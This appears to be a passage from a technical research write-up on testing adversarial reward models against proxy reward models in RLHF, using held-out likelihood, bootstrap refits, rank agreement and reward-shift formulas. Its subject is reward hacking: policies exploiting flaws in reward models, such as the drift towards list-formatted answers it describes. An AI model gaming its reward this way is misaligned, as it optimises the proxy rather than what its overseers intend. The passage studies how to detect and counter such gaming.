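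*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines its set by the sum of squared differences between a candidate's margins and the fitted model's. This measure gives a change of 0.5 in a margin the same weight wherever it occurs, but the effect on expected loss varies. Moving a margin from 0 to 0.5 raises expected loss by about 0.031 nats if the true margin is 0, while moving it from 5 to 4.5 raises it by about 0.001 nats if the true margin is 5. An adversary could therefore satisfy one criterion and fail the other, so a test has to use the one that defined the adversary's set.

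### Likelihood-ratio thresholds

Classical statistics gives much smaller slacks. The chi-square threshold of 1.92 nats from the earlier example applies to a single contrast, such as the relative value of one policy, chosen before anyone saw the data. For all d coefficients of a regular model together, the slack is half the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is 537 nats for 1,000 coefficients.

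In a regular model, an excess loss of ζ lets the adversary lower one policy's relative value by about √(2ζ) standard errors, which is about 2 standard errors for a slack of 1.92 and 33 for a slack of 537. Training selects policies for their high proxy scores, and only the larger slack protects against this selection, because its guarantee covers all policies at once.

The table compares these slacks for 1,000 features and 50,000 training pairs, with a proxy loss of 0.600 per pair and δ = 0.05. It also includes the bootstrap refits described below.

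| Basis for the slack | Total (nats) | Per training pair |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, one policy fixed in advance | 1.92 | 0.00004 |
| Typical bootstrap refit | about 500 | 0.010 |
| Likelihood ratio, all 1,000 coefficients | 537 | 0.011 |
| d log(N/δ), constant set to 1 | 13,800 | 0.28 |
| For comparison: equal rewards for all responses | 4,660 | 0.093 |

Neural networks break the assumptions behind the chi-square thresholds. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) lists the usual conditions, which include that different parameters give different predictions and that the data carry some information about every direction in parameter space. In a network, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the rewards, and 50,000 labels leave a vast number of directions unconstrained in a model with billions of weights. Counting weights also makes the slack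 absurdly large. For 7 billion weights it would be about 3.5 billion nats, while giving every response the same reward produces a total log loss of under 35,000 nats.

*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) describes a setting outside neural networks where the chi-square threshold also has no justification. *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks* (2023) presents a first implementation of likelihood-ratio intervals for networks with more parameters than data points. That is some evidence that the approach is feasible for large models, but it doesn't determine how much slack to use for a pessimistic reward model.

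Wasserman and colleagues avoid these conditions by using held-out data. They fit any model on one part of the data, then admit every candidate whose summed loss on the other part exceeds the fitted model's by at most ln(1/α). For 95% confidence, the limit is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. On the held-out part, the fitted model's likelihood divided by the true model's has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 20 with a probability of at most 5%, so the true model is excluded at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any number of parameters.

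The limit of 3.0 is far below 537 because the two apply to different losses. The proxy's fit to noise gives it an advantage of about 500 nats over the true reward on the training pairs, but not on fresh pairs. A slack therefore can't be transferred between the training loss and the summed held-out loss. The held-out guarantee also comes with a larger set. Wasserman and colleagues find that for a normal distribution in many dimensions, with the data split in half, the squared radius of the held-out set is about four times that of the classical one.

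The 3.0-nat limit tests only whether the held-out labels rule out the adversary as the true reward. The intended adversary from a set based on training loss may well fail this test. With a gap of 0.010 per pair, it would far exceed the limit on 5,000 held-out pairs, even though it did exactly what the game requires. Failing therefore doesn't prove that the adversary is vacuous. The guarantee also requires that the held-out pairs played no part in training the proxy, including the decision about when to stop. The result also depends on the split. Wasserman and colleagues show that averaging the likelihood ratios over several splits preserves the guarantee, but each new split would mean training both reward models again.

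### Refitted proxies as a baseline

A more practical yardstick comes from retraining the proxy several times, each time with a new random seed or a bootstrap sample (a dataset of the same size drawn with replacement from the original pairs). The spread of the refits' losses around the original proxy's loss shows how much the loss varies without pessimistic training. Yang and colleagues already train several reward models by bootstrapping, though they use them to choose informative comparisons and discount uncertain values.

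In the regular linear model, this baseline agrees with the classical threshold. The excess loss of a bootstrap refit on the original training pairs averages d/2 nats, or 500 in the example, and its 95% point is about 537. Bootstrapping doesn't require a parameter count, which makes it attractive for networks, where the count is meaningless. Refitting with new seeds alone gives a weaker baseline, because it varies the starting weights and the order of the data but not the sample of annotators' choices. For a linear model trained to convergence, every seed gives the same reward, so the spread is zero however small the dataset.

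Suppose the adversary's held-out gap is 0.003. If five bootstrap refits have held-out gaps between 0.007 and 0.012 relative to the original proxy, the adversary predicts new labels better than any of them, and its gap is unremarkable. If the refits' gaps lie between −0.001 and 0.001, the adversary's gap is larger than any that chance produced. The gaps being compared must all come from training data or all from held-out data. Five refits give only a rough limit, because a sixth made in the same way would have the largest gap about one time in six. With 19 refits, the chance that another would have the largest gap falls to one in 20.

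The baseline has no general guarantee. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) notes that standard bootstrapping isn't necessarily valid where the regularity conditions fail. The refits also share an architecture and a data source, so they can all make the same mistake, and their spread may understate the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of ensembles prohibitive for large language models in online training. But this test needs the refits only once, before adversarial training starts, and they take little compute if the reward model is a single layer on a frozen network. The refitted-proxy baseline is still probably the best available option for a neural reward model, because it measures the variation of the actual training procedure.

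### Accuracy is a poor substitute

Reward-model evaluations often report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so an adversary that halves every margin changes the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy. For example, if a proxy's margins are all 2 or −2 and it is right in 88% of pairs, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, its loss is 0.365 nats per pair. Halving the margins raises the loss by 0.067 to 0.432, which adds up to about 3,400 nats over 50,000 pairs.

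Halving can also improve the fit. If the same proxy were right in only 73% of pairs, its margins would be twice as large as they should be, and halving them would lower the loss from 0.665 to 0.582. An adversary can therefore get a favorable held-out gap merely by shrinking an overconfident proxy's rewards. To remove this effect, one can fit a single multiplier to each model's margins on a separate set of pairs and repeat the test with the rescaled margins. Any remaining gap comes from changes other than overall scale.

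Accuracy can even rank an adversary outside the confidence set above the intended one. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the proxy is right in 76 of the 104 comparisons, 73 with A and 3 with C. The intended adversary for "always C" moves C below B and is right in 74, with an excess loss of 1.92 nats. Another adversary leaves C's score unchanged and lowers A's from 0.99 to 0.01. It is right in 76 comparisons, like the proxy, but its excess loss is 10.8 nats, more than five times the slack, so it is outside the confidence set.

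Accuracy also counts all errors equally. A margin of −0.1 has a log loss of 0.74 nats and a margin of −8 has a log loss of 8.0, but each counts as one error. An adversary that imposes extreme penalties on a few well-liked responses would therefore lose little accuracy.

### Label noise

Ordinary inconsistency among annotators does no harm to the test, because the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for it.

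Errors unrelated to the rewards are harder to handle. Suppose that annotators click the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. These misclicks lower the win rate of a response with a true lead of 4 from 98% to 89%, and a proxy that fits the labels learns a lead of about 2.05. On held-out labels with the same rate of misclicks, the true reward's loss on such a pair is 0.476 nats and the proxy's is 0.356. The true reward would fail the test by 0.12 nats per pair, and an adversary that compressed large margins could pass it.

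The guarantee for the 3.0-nat limit fails for the same reason. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses that the guarantee requires a correctly specified model, which here means that some reward in the class produces the label probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula. If the misclick rate is known, perhaps because annotators judged some pairs twice, it can be built into both models' predictions. With a rate of 10%, the predicted probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × sigmoid(m). Alternatively, several people can label each held-out pair. The standard error should then group their labels together, as it does comparisons of the same prompt.

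### Two blind spots

A low held-out loss can rule out some vacuous adversaries, but it is not evidence of protection. An adversary that never moved from the proxy passes the held-out test. Its margins equal the proxy's, so every D_i is zero and so is the gap. The toothless adversary in the earlier example raised the loss by only 0.0009 nats, too little to distinguish from zero with any realistic number of held-out pairs. Xu and colleagues report that their adversary's prediction loss stayed as low as the proxy's, which would also be true of an adversary that had learned nothing.

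The test also doesn't cover responses unlike those in the data. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, while the policy drifts towards responses found in neither set. Pan and colleagues' method, which calibrates a reward model's uncertainty on held-out data, has the same limit. Its guarantee assumes that the calibration data and the policy's responses are exchangeable (roughly, that they could have come from the same source in any order), which is no longer true once the policy has drifted.

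An adversary could penalize only unfamiliar responses, such as c in the earlier toy problem, and have no held-out gap. New comparisons between the policy's current responses and the reference policy's would extend the test to such responses, but only until further training changes what the policy produces.

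## Rank agreement: which orderings did the adversary change?

Comparing how two reward models rank the same responses requires no human labels, so it can be done on responses that no annotator has judged. These include the policy's latest responses, which are not in the held-out preference pairs.

### Three measures on one prompt

Suppose a prompt has five responses, D to H, and the proxy scores them 2.4, 1.9, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.3. The adversary lowers D to 0.8 and leaves the other scores alone, so its order is E, F, D, G, H.

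Kendall's tau counts pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if both models prefer the same response and discordant if they prefer different ones:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Five responses form ten pairs. D has fallen behind E and F, so two pairs are discordant, eight are concordant, and τ is 0.6. τ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. The two models agree on (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, which is 80% here.

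Spearman's correlation compares positions in the two orders. If response i moves by d_i places and there are n responses without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

D moves two places and E and F move one each, so the squared moves add up to 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Because the moves are squared, one long move counts for more than several short ones.

Top-response agreement is the share of prompts on which both models give the highest score to the same response. Here the proxy scores D highest and the adversary scores E highest, so this prompt counts as a disagreement.

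| Change to the proxy's scores | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation | Same top response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve all five | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| Lower G from 0.4 to −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes |
| Lower D from 2.4 to 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | no |
| Lower D from 2.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
| Lower D from 2.4 to −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | no |

Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation usually lead to the same conclusion. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares the rankings of different reward models on the same prompt, and its results with the two measures closely match. Tau is easier to interpret because it converts directly to the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way.

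Both formulas need a correction for ties. Reward models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can give two responses the same score. The usual correction is tau-b, which *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses because ties are common in its data. Tau-b keeps the numerator and divides it by √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)), where n₀ is the number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. If the adversary ties G with H and changes nothing else, the uncorrected tau is 0.9 and tau-b is 0.95. If the adversary gives all five responses the same score, tau-b is undefined. These prompts are worth counting separately, because dropping them would hide an adversary that has stopped distinguishing between responses.

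### Why pooling prompts goes wrong

Rewards for answers to different prompts aren't comparable, because each prompt has its own free constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models and handled these constants by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Rank measures don't need this penalty if we compute them separately for each prompt.

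Suppose someone instead pools 100 prompts with five responses each. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs of responses, or 0.8%, share a prompt. An adversary that starts from the proxy's weights may keep most of the proxy's constants. If those constants are far apart, the adversary could reverse the order of the responses to every prompt and still have a pooled tau of 0.98. An adversary that kept every order but added a large random constant to each prompt's scores would have a pooled tau near 0, although it would give the policy the same incentives as the proxy.

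The problem also occurs outside language models. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, warns that pooling tasks can mix differences between tasks with differences within them.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) computes rank correlations separately for each question, and *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) computes tau-b for each query and then averages. Averaging per-prompt values also suits reward models, because tau from a single prompt is noisy. For two unrelated orderings of five responses, tau has a standard deviation of 0.41, but the average over 400 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02.

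### Shrunken margins and near-ties

Rank measures ignore scale as well as constants, so a tau of 1 doesn't establish that the adversary left the rewards unchanged. If the adversary halves every reward, tau is still 1, but the policy's relative value is halved. If training includes a KL penalty, halving the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty.

Near-ties cause the opposite problem, because a swap between two responses that score 1.00 and 1.01 lowers Kendall's tau as much as a swap between two that score 0 and 3. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a reward model for robots on images, found a large difference in tau between expert and random behavior. It attributes this to the smaller reward differences within random behavior, which make the order harder to predict.

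Late in training, a policy's responses to a prompt may be very similar and have almost equal proxy scores. Tau on these responses can then fall merely because small changes in reward reverse the order of many nearly tied pairs. To avoid this, one can leave out pairs whose proxy scores differ by less than some cutoff, such as 0.2, and apply the same cutoff to every group of responses in the comparison.

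### Distances between reward functions

Some measures use the size of reward differences but ignore changes that don't affect behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced one, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), for tasks in which an agent moves through a series of states. EPIC first removes potential shaping from the two rewards being compared. Potential shaping is a bonus that depends only on the states before and after a move and never changes which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the rewards over a chosen distribution of moves and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Two rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive factor have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

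For a language model, the prompt can be treated as the state and the whole response as a single action that ends the task. Shaping then adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt. A simple counterpart of EPIC subtracts each prompt's average reward over a common set of responses, then computes a distance from the correlation between the two reward functions' remaining values. In the example, lowering D to 1.8, 0.8 and −1.0 gives distances of 0.11, 0.35 and 0.68. Halving every score gives a distance of 0, so this measure also misses an adversary that only shrinks margins.

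EPIC requires choosing a distribution of transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimizing one reward instead of the other, provided the distribution covers the transitions that either reward's optimal policy makes. The bound grows with the largest ratio between how often one of these policies makes a transition and how often the distribution includes it. A small distance on the preference data therefore gives little assurance about a policy that now produces new kinds of responses. Computing EPIC exactly also requires every possible transition between states, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as feasible only in small environments.

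In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticize EPIC's guarantee because it covers only optimal policies. They want to bound how much any policy change that improves return under one reward can lower return under the other, as a fraction of the other's total range. They show that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound of this kind, while their STARC distances provide both. To compute a STARC distance, they remove shaping and any differences that leave each action's expected reward unchanged, divide each resulting reward by its size, and measure the distance between the two.

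A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order, which is a stricter condition than ranking all responses the same way. Suppose one model scores three responses 3, 1 and 0, and another scores them 3, 2.9 and 0. Both rank the responses the same way, so tau is 1. A policy that gives the first and third responses equally often averages 1.5 under both models. A policy that always gives the second response scores 1 under the first model and 2.9 under the second, so it is the worse policy under the first model and the better one under the second.

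In small random environments with 49,152 pairs of rewards, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Computing a STARC distance requires at least samples of how the environment responds to actions. These are easy to get for a language model, where each new token extends the text, but there are too many possible responses to enumerate, and estimates from samples can be poor. When Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a robot-arm reward and a shaped version of it, they got about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for the reversed reward was 1.7, so the estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflation to sampling noise, which always adds to the distance.

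Wolf and colleagues use a simpler comparison for language models. They rescale each model's rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, then measure how much the two distributions differ. The difference between the proxy and the gold reward rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point. But this measure doesn't depend on which response received which score. If an adversary swapped the scores of good and bad responses, its rewards would have the same distribution as the proxy's, so the measured difference would be zero.

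### Agreement split by coverage

An overall tau can't distinguish a working adversary from a vacuous one. In the earlier example, annotators compared A with B 100 times and C with B only 4 times, and the proxy's order is C, A, B. The intended adversary for "always C" has the order A, B, C, and the vacuous adversary has B, C, A. Both have a tau of −0.33 and a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with the proxy.

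The intended and vacuous adversaries reverse different pairs. The intended adversary keeps the well-tested order of A and B and reverses the two pairs that involve C. The vacuous adversary keeps C above A but reverses A and B, which contradicts most of the evidence.

The central rule is to compute rank agreement with the proxy separately on well-covered pairs and on fresh samples from the policy the adversary trained against. A working adversary keeps agreement high on the well-covered pairs and lowers it on the policy's samples, mainly by demoting responses the proxy overrates. Near-perfect agreement on both suggests a toothless adversary. If agreement falls sharply on the well-covered pairs, the adversary is probably vacuous, unless the method ignores the proxy's ranking by design.

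Near-perfect agreement on both also occurs if plentiful data left the adversary little to correct, or if it only shrank the margins.

A low tau on the policy's samples is weaker evidence, because randomly shuffling those samples would also produce a low tau. The responses whose rank fell furthest should be ones that the data cover poorly, and reading a few dozen of them is a quick way to check.

Fresh samples should include responses from the reference policy, because the adversary's task is to lower the policy's responses relative to these. Suppose the proxy scores three policy responses 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 and two reference responses 1.0 and 0.5, and the adversary subtracts 4 from each policy response. Among the policy's responses, tau is 1 and the adversary looks toothless. But all six pairs of a policy response and a reference response have reversed, and tau over all five responses is −0.2.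 Reporting the two kinds of pairs separately shows that the adversary lowered all the policy's responses without distinguishing the better ones from the worse ones.

Held-out preference pairs are the natural source of well-covered pairs, although some, like C against B, may belong to a rare type. The reward model's internal features can be used to sort responses by familiarity. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response's features lie from the average for the supervised model's outputs, relative to the spread in each direction. If the features follow a normal distribution, this distance yields a p-value, and the method flags responses whose p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. Responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers.

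A similar cutoff could separate the policy's familiar samples from its unfamiliar ones. But it would measure similarity to the supervised model's outputs, which matches coverage only if the preference data contain similar responses. The result also came from a reward model with specially trained features, and an ordinary reward model may separate the responses less cleanly.

### The top response and best-of-n selection

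Best-of-n selection draws n responses from a policy and returns the one with the highest reward, so the order of the others has no effect. In the table of five responses, lowering G to −0.4 and lowering D to 1.8 both give a tau of 0.8, but only the change to D changes which response the user receives.

The mismatch between tau and best-of-n selection grows with n. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so if the adversary swaps only the top two, tau is still 0.98, yet best-of-16 returns a different response. Reversing the order of the other fourteen while keeping the top two in place lowers tau to −0.52 but doesn't change which response best-of-16 returns. Anyone who uses the adversarial reward for best-of-n selection should therefore report top-response agreement and the gap in reward between the two models' choices, since a swap between near-equals matters little.

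In reinforcement learning, all sampled responses affect the policy's update, so the lower ranks matter too. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that some reward models did well in best-of-n selection but lagged behind in reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization). These models were built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on prompts from a different source.

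### How much honest reward models disagree

Some disagreement would arise without any adversary. Two reward models that differ only in their random seed often rank unfamiliar responses differently, and that disagreement sets a noise floor for the test.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They varied only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on validation data from the same source as the training data. For the largest size on a summarization task, the average accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

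On samples from a supervised fine-tuned policy, the same reward models often chose different summaries. The table shows how often they chose the same top response at the largest size.

| Number of samples (n) | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

With two samples per prompt, top-response agreement is the share of pairs that both models order the same way, so it converts to an average Kendall's tau. That average is 0.56 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.72 for models that share a pretraining seed but differ in fine-tuning seed. An adversary with a tau of 0.7 on such samples would have changed the proxy's order about as much as a new fine-tuning seed did.

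During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries per prompt from the current policy every 2,000 steps and computed Spearman's correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. A floor measured on the starting policy's samples is therefore too high later in training and has to be remeasured on the current policy's samples.

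*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found the same instability. It trained several reward heads, small output modules that produce the score, on one frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The heads were trained identically but gave different scores to the same prompts and responses in a standard benchmark.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies a different problem, inferring reward functions from human decisions. One method's rewards had a correlation of 0.80 between two seeds, while its top-1 score for matching people's choices varied by at most 0.005. Rewards from this method and a competing one had correlations of 0.78 and 0.76. Without the second seed, one might have attributed all of the difference between the two methods' rewards to the choice of method.

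Refitting the proxy with new seeds or resampled data shows how much reordering to expect from retraining alone. Suppose the refits have an average tau with the proxy of 0.85 on well-covered pairs and 0.65 on the policy's samples. An adversary at 0.84 and 0.40 has reordered the well-covered pairs about as much as a refit would, but the policy's samples much more. An adversary at 0.50 and 0.40 probably no longer fits the data. One at 0.99 and 0.97 has changed both orderings less than a refit would. Some of that closeness is expected if the adversary started from the proxy's weights, but after a full training run it suggests that the adversary is toothless.

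Refits can agree and still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies for a dialogue task on individual reward models and on a combination of five. Under the combination and three of its members, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. The reward models shared the error, so their rankings could agree on the responses that the policy was exploiting. If an adversary demoted such lists, its rank agreement would fall well below the noise floor, as it should. Deciding whether the lists deserve their lower rank requires human raters or another gold reward.

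## Reward shift: how far the adversary moved and how far it could have

Rank agreement shows which responses changed places but not how far their rewards moved. The reward shift measures that distance:

Δ = V(π, proxy reward) − V(π, adversarial reward).

A reward shift of 0.4 is hard to judge on its own, because it may be nearly the largest shift that the preference data allow or only a small fraction of it. For a linear reward model, a short calculation gives the largest shift that a chosen slack permits, and an approximation extends the calculation to neural networks.

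### Measuring the shift

For each prompt, draw a response a from the policy and a response b from the reference policy, score both with both reward models, and compute

[proxy(a) − proxy(b)] − [adversary(a) − adversary(b)].

The average over prompts estimates Δ. If the per-prompt values have a standard deviation of 1.5, 500 prompts give a standard error of about 0.07.

Raw mean scores can be badly misleading, as two invented adversaries show:

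| Reward model | Mean score, policy | Mean score, reference | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| First adversary | −3.0 | −4.3 | 1.3 |
| Second adversary | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The first adversary lowered the policy's mean score by 5.1, but 4.7 of that was a uniform penalty with no effect on training, so the shift is only 0.4. The second adversary did not change the policy's mean score but raised the scores of the reference responses, for a shift of 1.6. Judged only by the policy's mean score, the first adversary would seem severe and the second inactive.

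Training code can distort the logged reward further. Zhang and colleagues started from a PPO implementation that divides rewards by their running standard deviation. The standard deviation kept growing, which shrank the rewards and hurt learning, so they removed the scaling. They then found that subtracting a penalty acted like lowering the learning rate, and they rescaled the penalized reward to the size of the original. After such rescaling, the logged reward no longer shows how much the adversary subtracted. The shift should therefore be computed directly from the reward models' outputs.

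### Log-odds or standard deviations

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. If the proxy gives a policy response a lead of 1.0 over a reference response, a shift that reduces the lead by 0.5 lowers the policy response's predicted chance of winning from 73% to 62%. Log-odds are the natural unit for comparing the shift with the preference loss, but they depend on the proxy's calibration. If the proxy's margins are twice as large as they should be, the same change in ranking looks twice as big.

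Dividing shifts by the proxy's standard deviation on reference samples makes them comparable between reward models with different scales. The standard deviation has to be computed within each prompt, since the arbitrary constant for each prompt would otherwise inflate it. If it is 0.8, a shift of 0.4 is half a standard deviation. Both relative values need the same divisor, because if each model's rewards were divided by its own standard deviation, an adversary that halved every reward would seem not to have moved.

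The calculations below use log-odds.

### The largest shift that the data permit

Suppose the reward is linear, so a response's reward is the dot product of its d-dimensional feature vector and a coefficient vector w. The policy's relative value is then w'g, where w' is the transpose of w and g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference policy's responses.

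For recorded pair i, let uᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let pᵢ be the probability that the proxy gives to the recorded label. Near the proxy's coefficients ŵ, the summed preference loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)'H(w − ŵ), with H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢ'.

There is no linear term because ŵ minimizes the loss. The matrix H is the curvature of the loss, which is large in directions that many comparisons tested and small in directions that few tested.

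The penalized adversary minimizes w'g + βL(w). Setting the derivative to zero gives g + βH(w − ŵ) = 0, so the adversary's coefficients are w = ŵ − H⁻¹g/β. Write q for g'H⁻¹g. Substituting the solution into the shift and into the loss gives

shift = q/β, and excess loss = q/(2β²).

The constrained adversary moves in the same direction until it has used its whole slack ζ. Its shift, the attainable shift, is

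√(2ζq).

The square root of q is the standard error of the policy's relative value, so the attainable shift is √(2ζ) standard errors.

For a policy with q = 0.04 (a standard error of 0.2), an adversary with a penalty weight of 0.1 shifts the relative value by 0.4 and uses 2 nats. With a slack of ζ = 20 nats, it could have shifted the value by 1.26. A penalty weight of √(q/(2ζ)), or about 0.032, would use all 20 nats.

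The shift also grows differently in the two games as the policy drifts away from the data. If q grows tenfold, to 0.4, the attainable shift at a slack of 20 grows from 1.26 to 4. Under a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, the shift grows from 0.4 to 4, and the excess loss rises from 2 nats to 20. A penalty weight that allows too small a shift early in training can therefore allow about the right shift later, and too large a shift later still.

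### Share of the attainable shift, and shift per nat

The first diagnostic is the measured shift divided by the attainable shift. In the example with a penalty weight of 0.1, that is 0.4/1.26, or 32%. The intended adversary would reach 100%.

The share of the attainable shift that the adversary achieves depends heavily on the slack, so it can't be interpreted unless the slack is also reported. With 1.92 nats, the threshold for one policy fixed in advance, the attainable shift is 0.39 and the adversary achieves 102% of it. With 537 nats, the threshold for all coefficients of a model with 1,000 features, the attainable shift is 6.6 and the same adversary achieves 6% of it.

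The second diagnostic is the shift divided by the excess training loss, and it requires neither a slack nor the matrix H. At the exact solution of the penalized game, this ratio equals 2β. The adversary keeps moving until one more nat of excess loss increases the shift by only β. Earlier nats increased it by more, because the loss rises slowly at first, and the average increase per nat is 2β.

Suppose training stops when the adversary has gone a fraction t of the way. The shift is then t times its final value and the excess loss is t² times its final value, so the ratio of shift to excess loss is 2β/t. The ratio is 4β if the adversary went halfway and 20β if it went a tenth of the way. A ratio well above 2β is therefore a sign that the adversary stopped short. A ratio below 2β means that it overshot, or that some of its changes raised the loss without lowering this policy's relative value.

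If the ratio is below β, the adversary's penalized objective is higher than the proxy's, so the adversary would have done better by not moving. This limit holds for any class of reward models that contains the proxy, and it doesn't rely on the quadratic approximation.

An adversary that stops short and also wastes loss can have the same ratio of shift to excess loss as an optimal one. With q = 0.04 and β = 0.1, an adversary that goes halfway to the optimum gets a shift of 0.2 for 0.5 nats of excess loss. If it adds another 0.5 nats without increasing the shift, its ratio falls to 0.2, which is exactly 2β, the ratio at the optimum. The waste can be detected by comparing the adversary's shift with the largest shift possible at the same excess loss. For 1 nat, that is √(2 × 1 × 0.04), or 0.28, so the adversary achieved 71% of the possible shift.

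The ratio also requires a proxy that minimizes the training loss. If the proxy's training stopped early, the adversary's first steps may improve the fit, and the excess loss can be negative. A copy of the proxy trained for the same number of extra steps, without the adversarial term, is a fairer starting point.

### Testing the formula on responses A, B and C

In the example with three responses, C won three of its four comparisons with B. The curvature for C's score is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so q is 1.33 for the policy that always answers C. At a slack of 1.92 nats, the formula gives an attainable shift of about 2.26, which is about 10% higher than the exact figure of 2.05. For A, which has 100 comparisons, the formula gives 0.44 and the exact figure is 0.43.

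The error for C arises because the curvature isn't constant. As the adversary lowers C's score from 1.10 towards 0, the curvature rises from 0.75 to 1, and the loss climbs faster than the formula assumes. Below 0 the curvature falls again, and far below 0 it almost vanishes. The exact solution of the penalized game for C shows both effects:

| Penalty weight β | Shift by formula | Exact shift | Exact excess loss (nats) | Exact shift per nat | 2β |
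|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 4.15 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 2.10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.04 | 4.12 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.34 | 3.92 | 5.30 | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 1/3 or less | 4 or more | infinite | infinite | – | – |

The ratio of shift to loss stays close to 2β even where the formula for the shift is off by a fifth. It begins to move away from 2β only when the adversary strongly contradicts the data.

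The approximation fails most seriously in the last row. A quadratic loss grows ever more steeply, so it would stop the adversary at any positive penalty weight β, but the real preference loss becomes almost linear. Once C's score is very low, lowering it by another 1 raises the loss by about 1 nat for each of the three comparisons that C won, or 3 nats in total. If β is at most one third, the penalty rises by no more than 1 for a gain of 1, and nothing stops the adversary from lowering the score further. A slightly lower penalty weight can therefore turn a moderate adversary into a vacuous one.

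In the same example, the adversary uses 1.92 nats on C when the penalty weight β is 0.53, so the expected ratio is about 1.06. The toothless adversary lowered C by 0.05 using 0.0009 nats, a ratio of about 55, so it covered 1.06/55, or about 2%, of the distance. The vacuous adversary lowered C by 5 using 245 nats. Its ratio of 0.02 is far below β, so this adversary can't be a solution of the game with that penalty weight.

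### Summed and averaged losses

Every formula above uses the weight on the summed loss, so a weight of b on the loss averaged over N pairs enters as b/N.

Whether the weight applies to the summed or the averaged loss can decide which way an adversary fails. With 50,000 pairs, q = 0.04 and a weight of 10 on the summed loss, the shift is 0.004 and the loss increases by 0.0002 nats, so the adversary is toothless. On the averaged loss, the same weight amounts to β = 0.0002, and the formulas predict a shift of 200 and an increase in loss of 500,000 nats. The formulas are not accurate for so large a shift, but a model that gives all responses equal rewards has a total loss of only about 34,700 nats on those pairs, so the data barely constrain this adversary.

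The two conventions also behave differently as the dataset grows. For a fixed policy and a fixed kind of comparison, H grows in proportion to N, and q shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

| Held fixed as N grows | Shift | Summed excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | falls like 1/√N | constant |
| Weight on the summed loss | falls like 1/N | falls like 1/N |
| Weight on the averaged loss | constant | grows like N |

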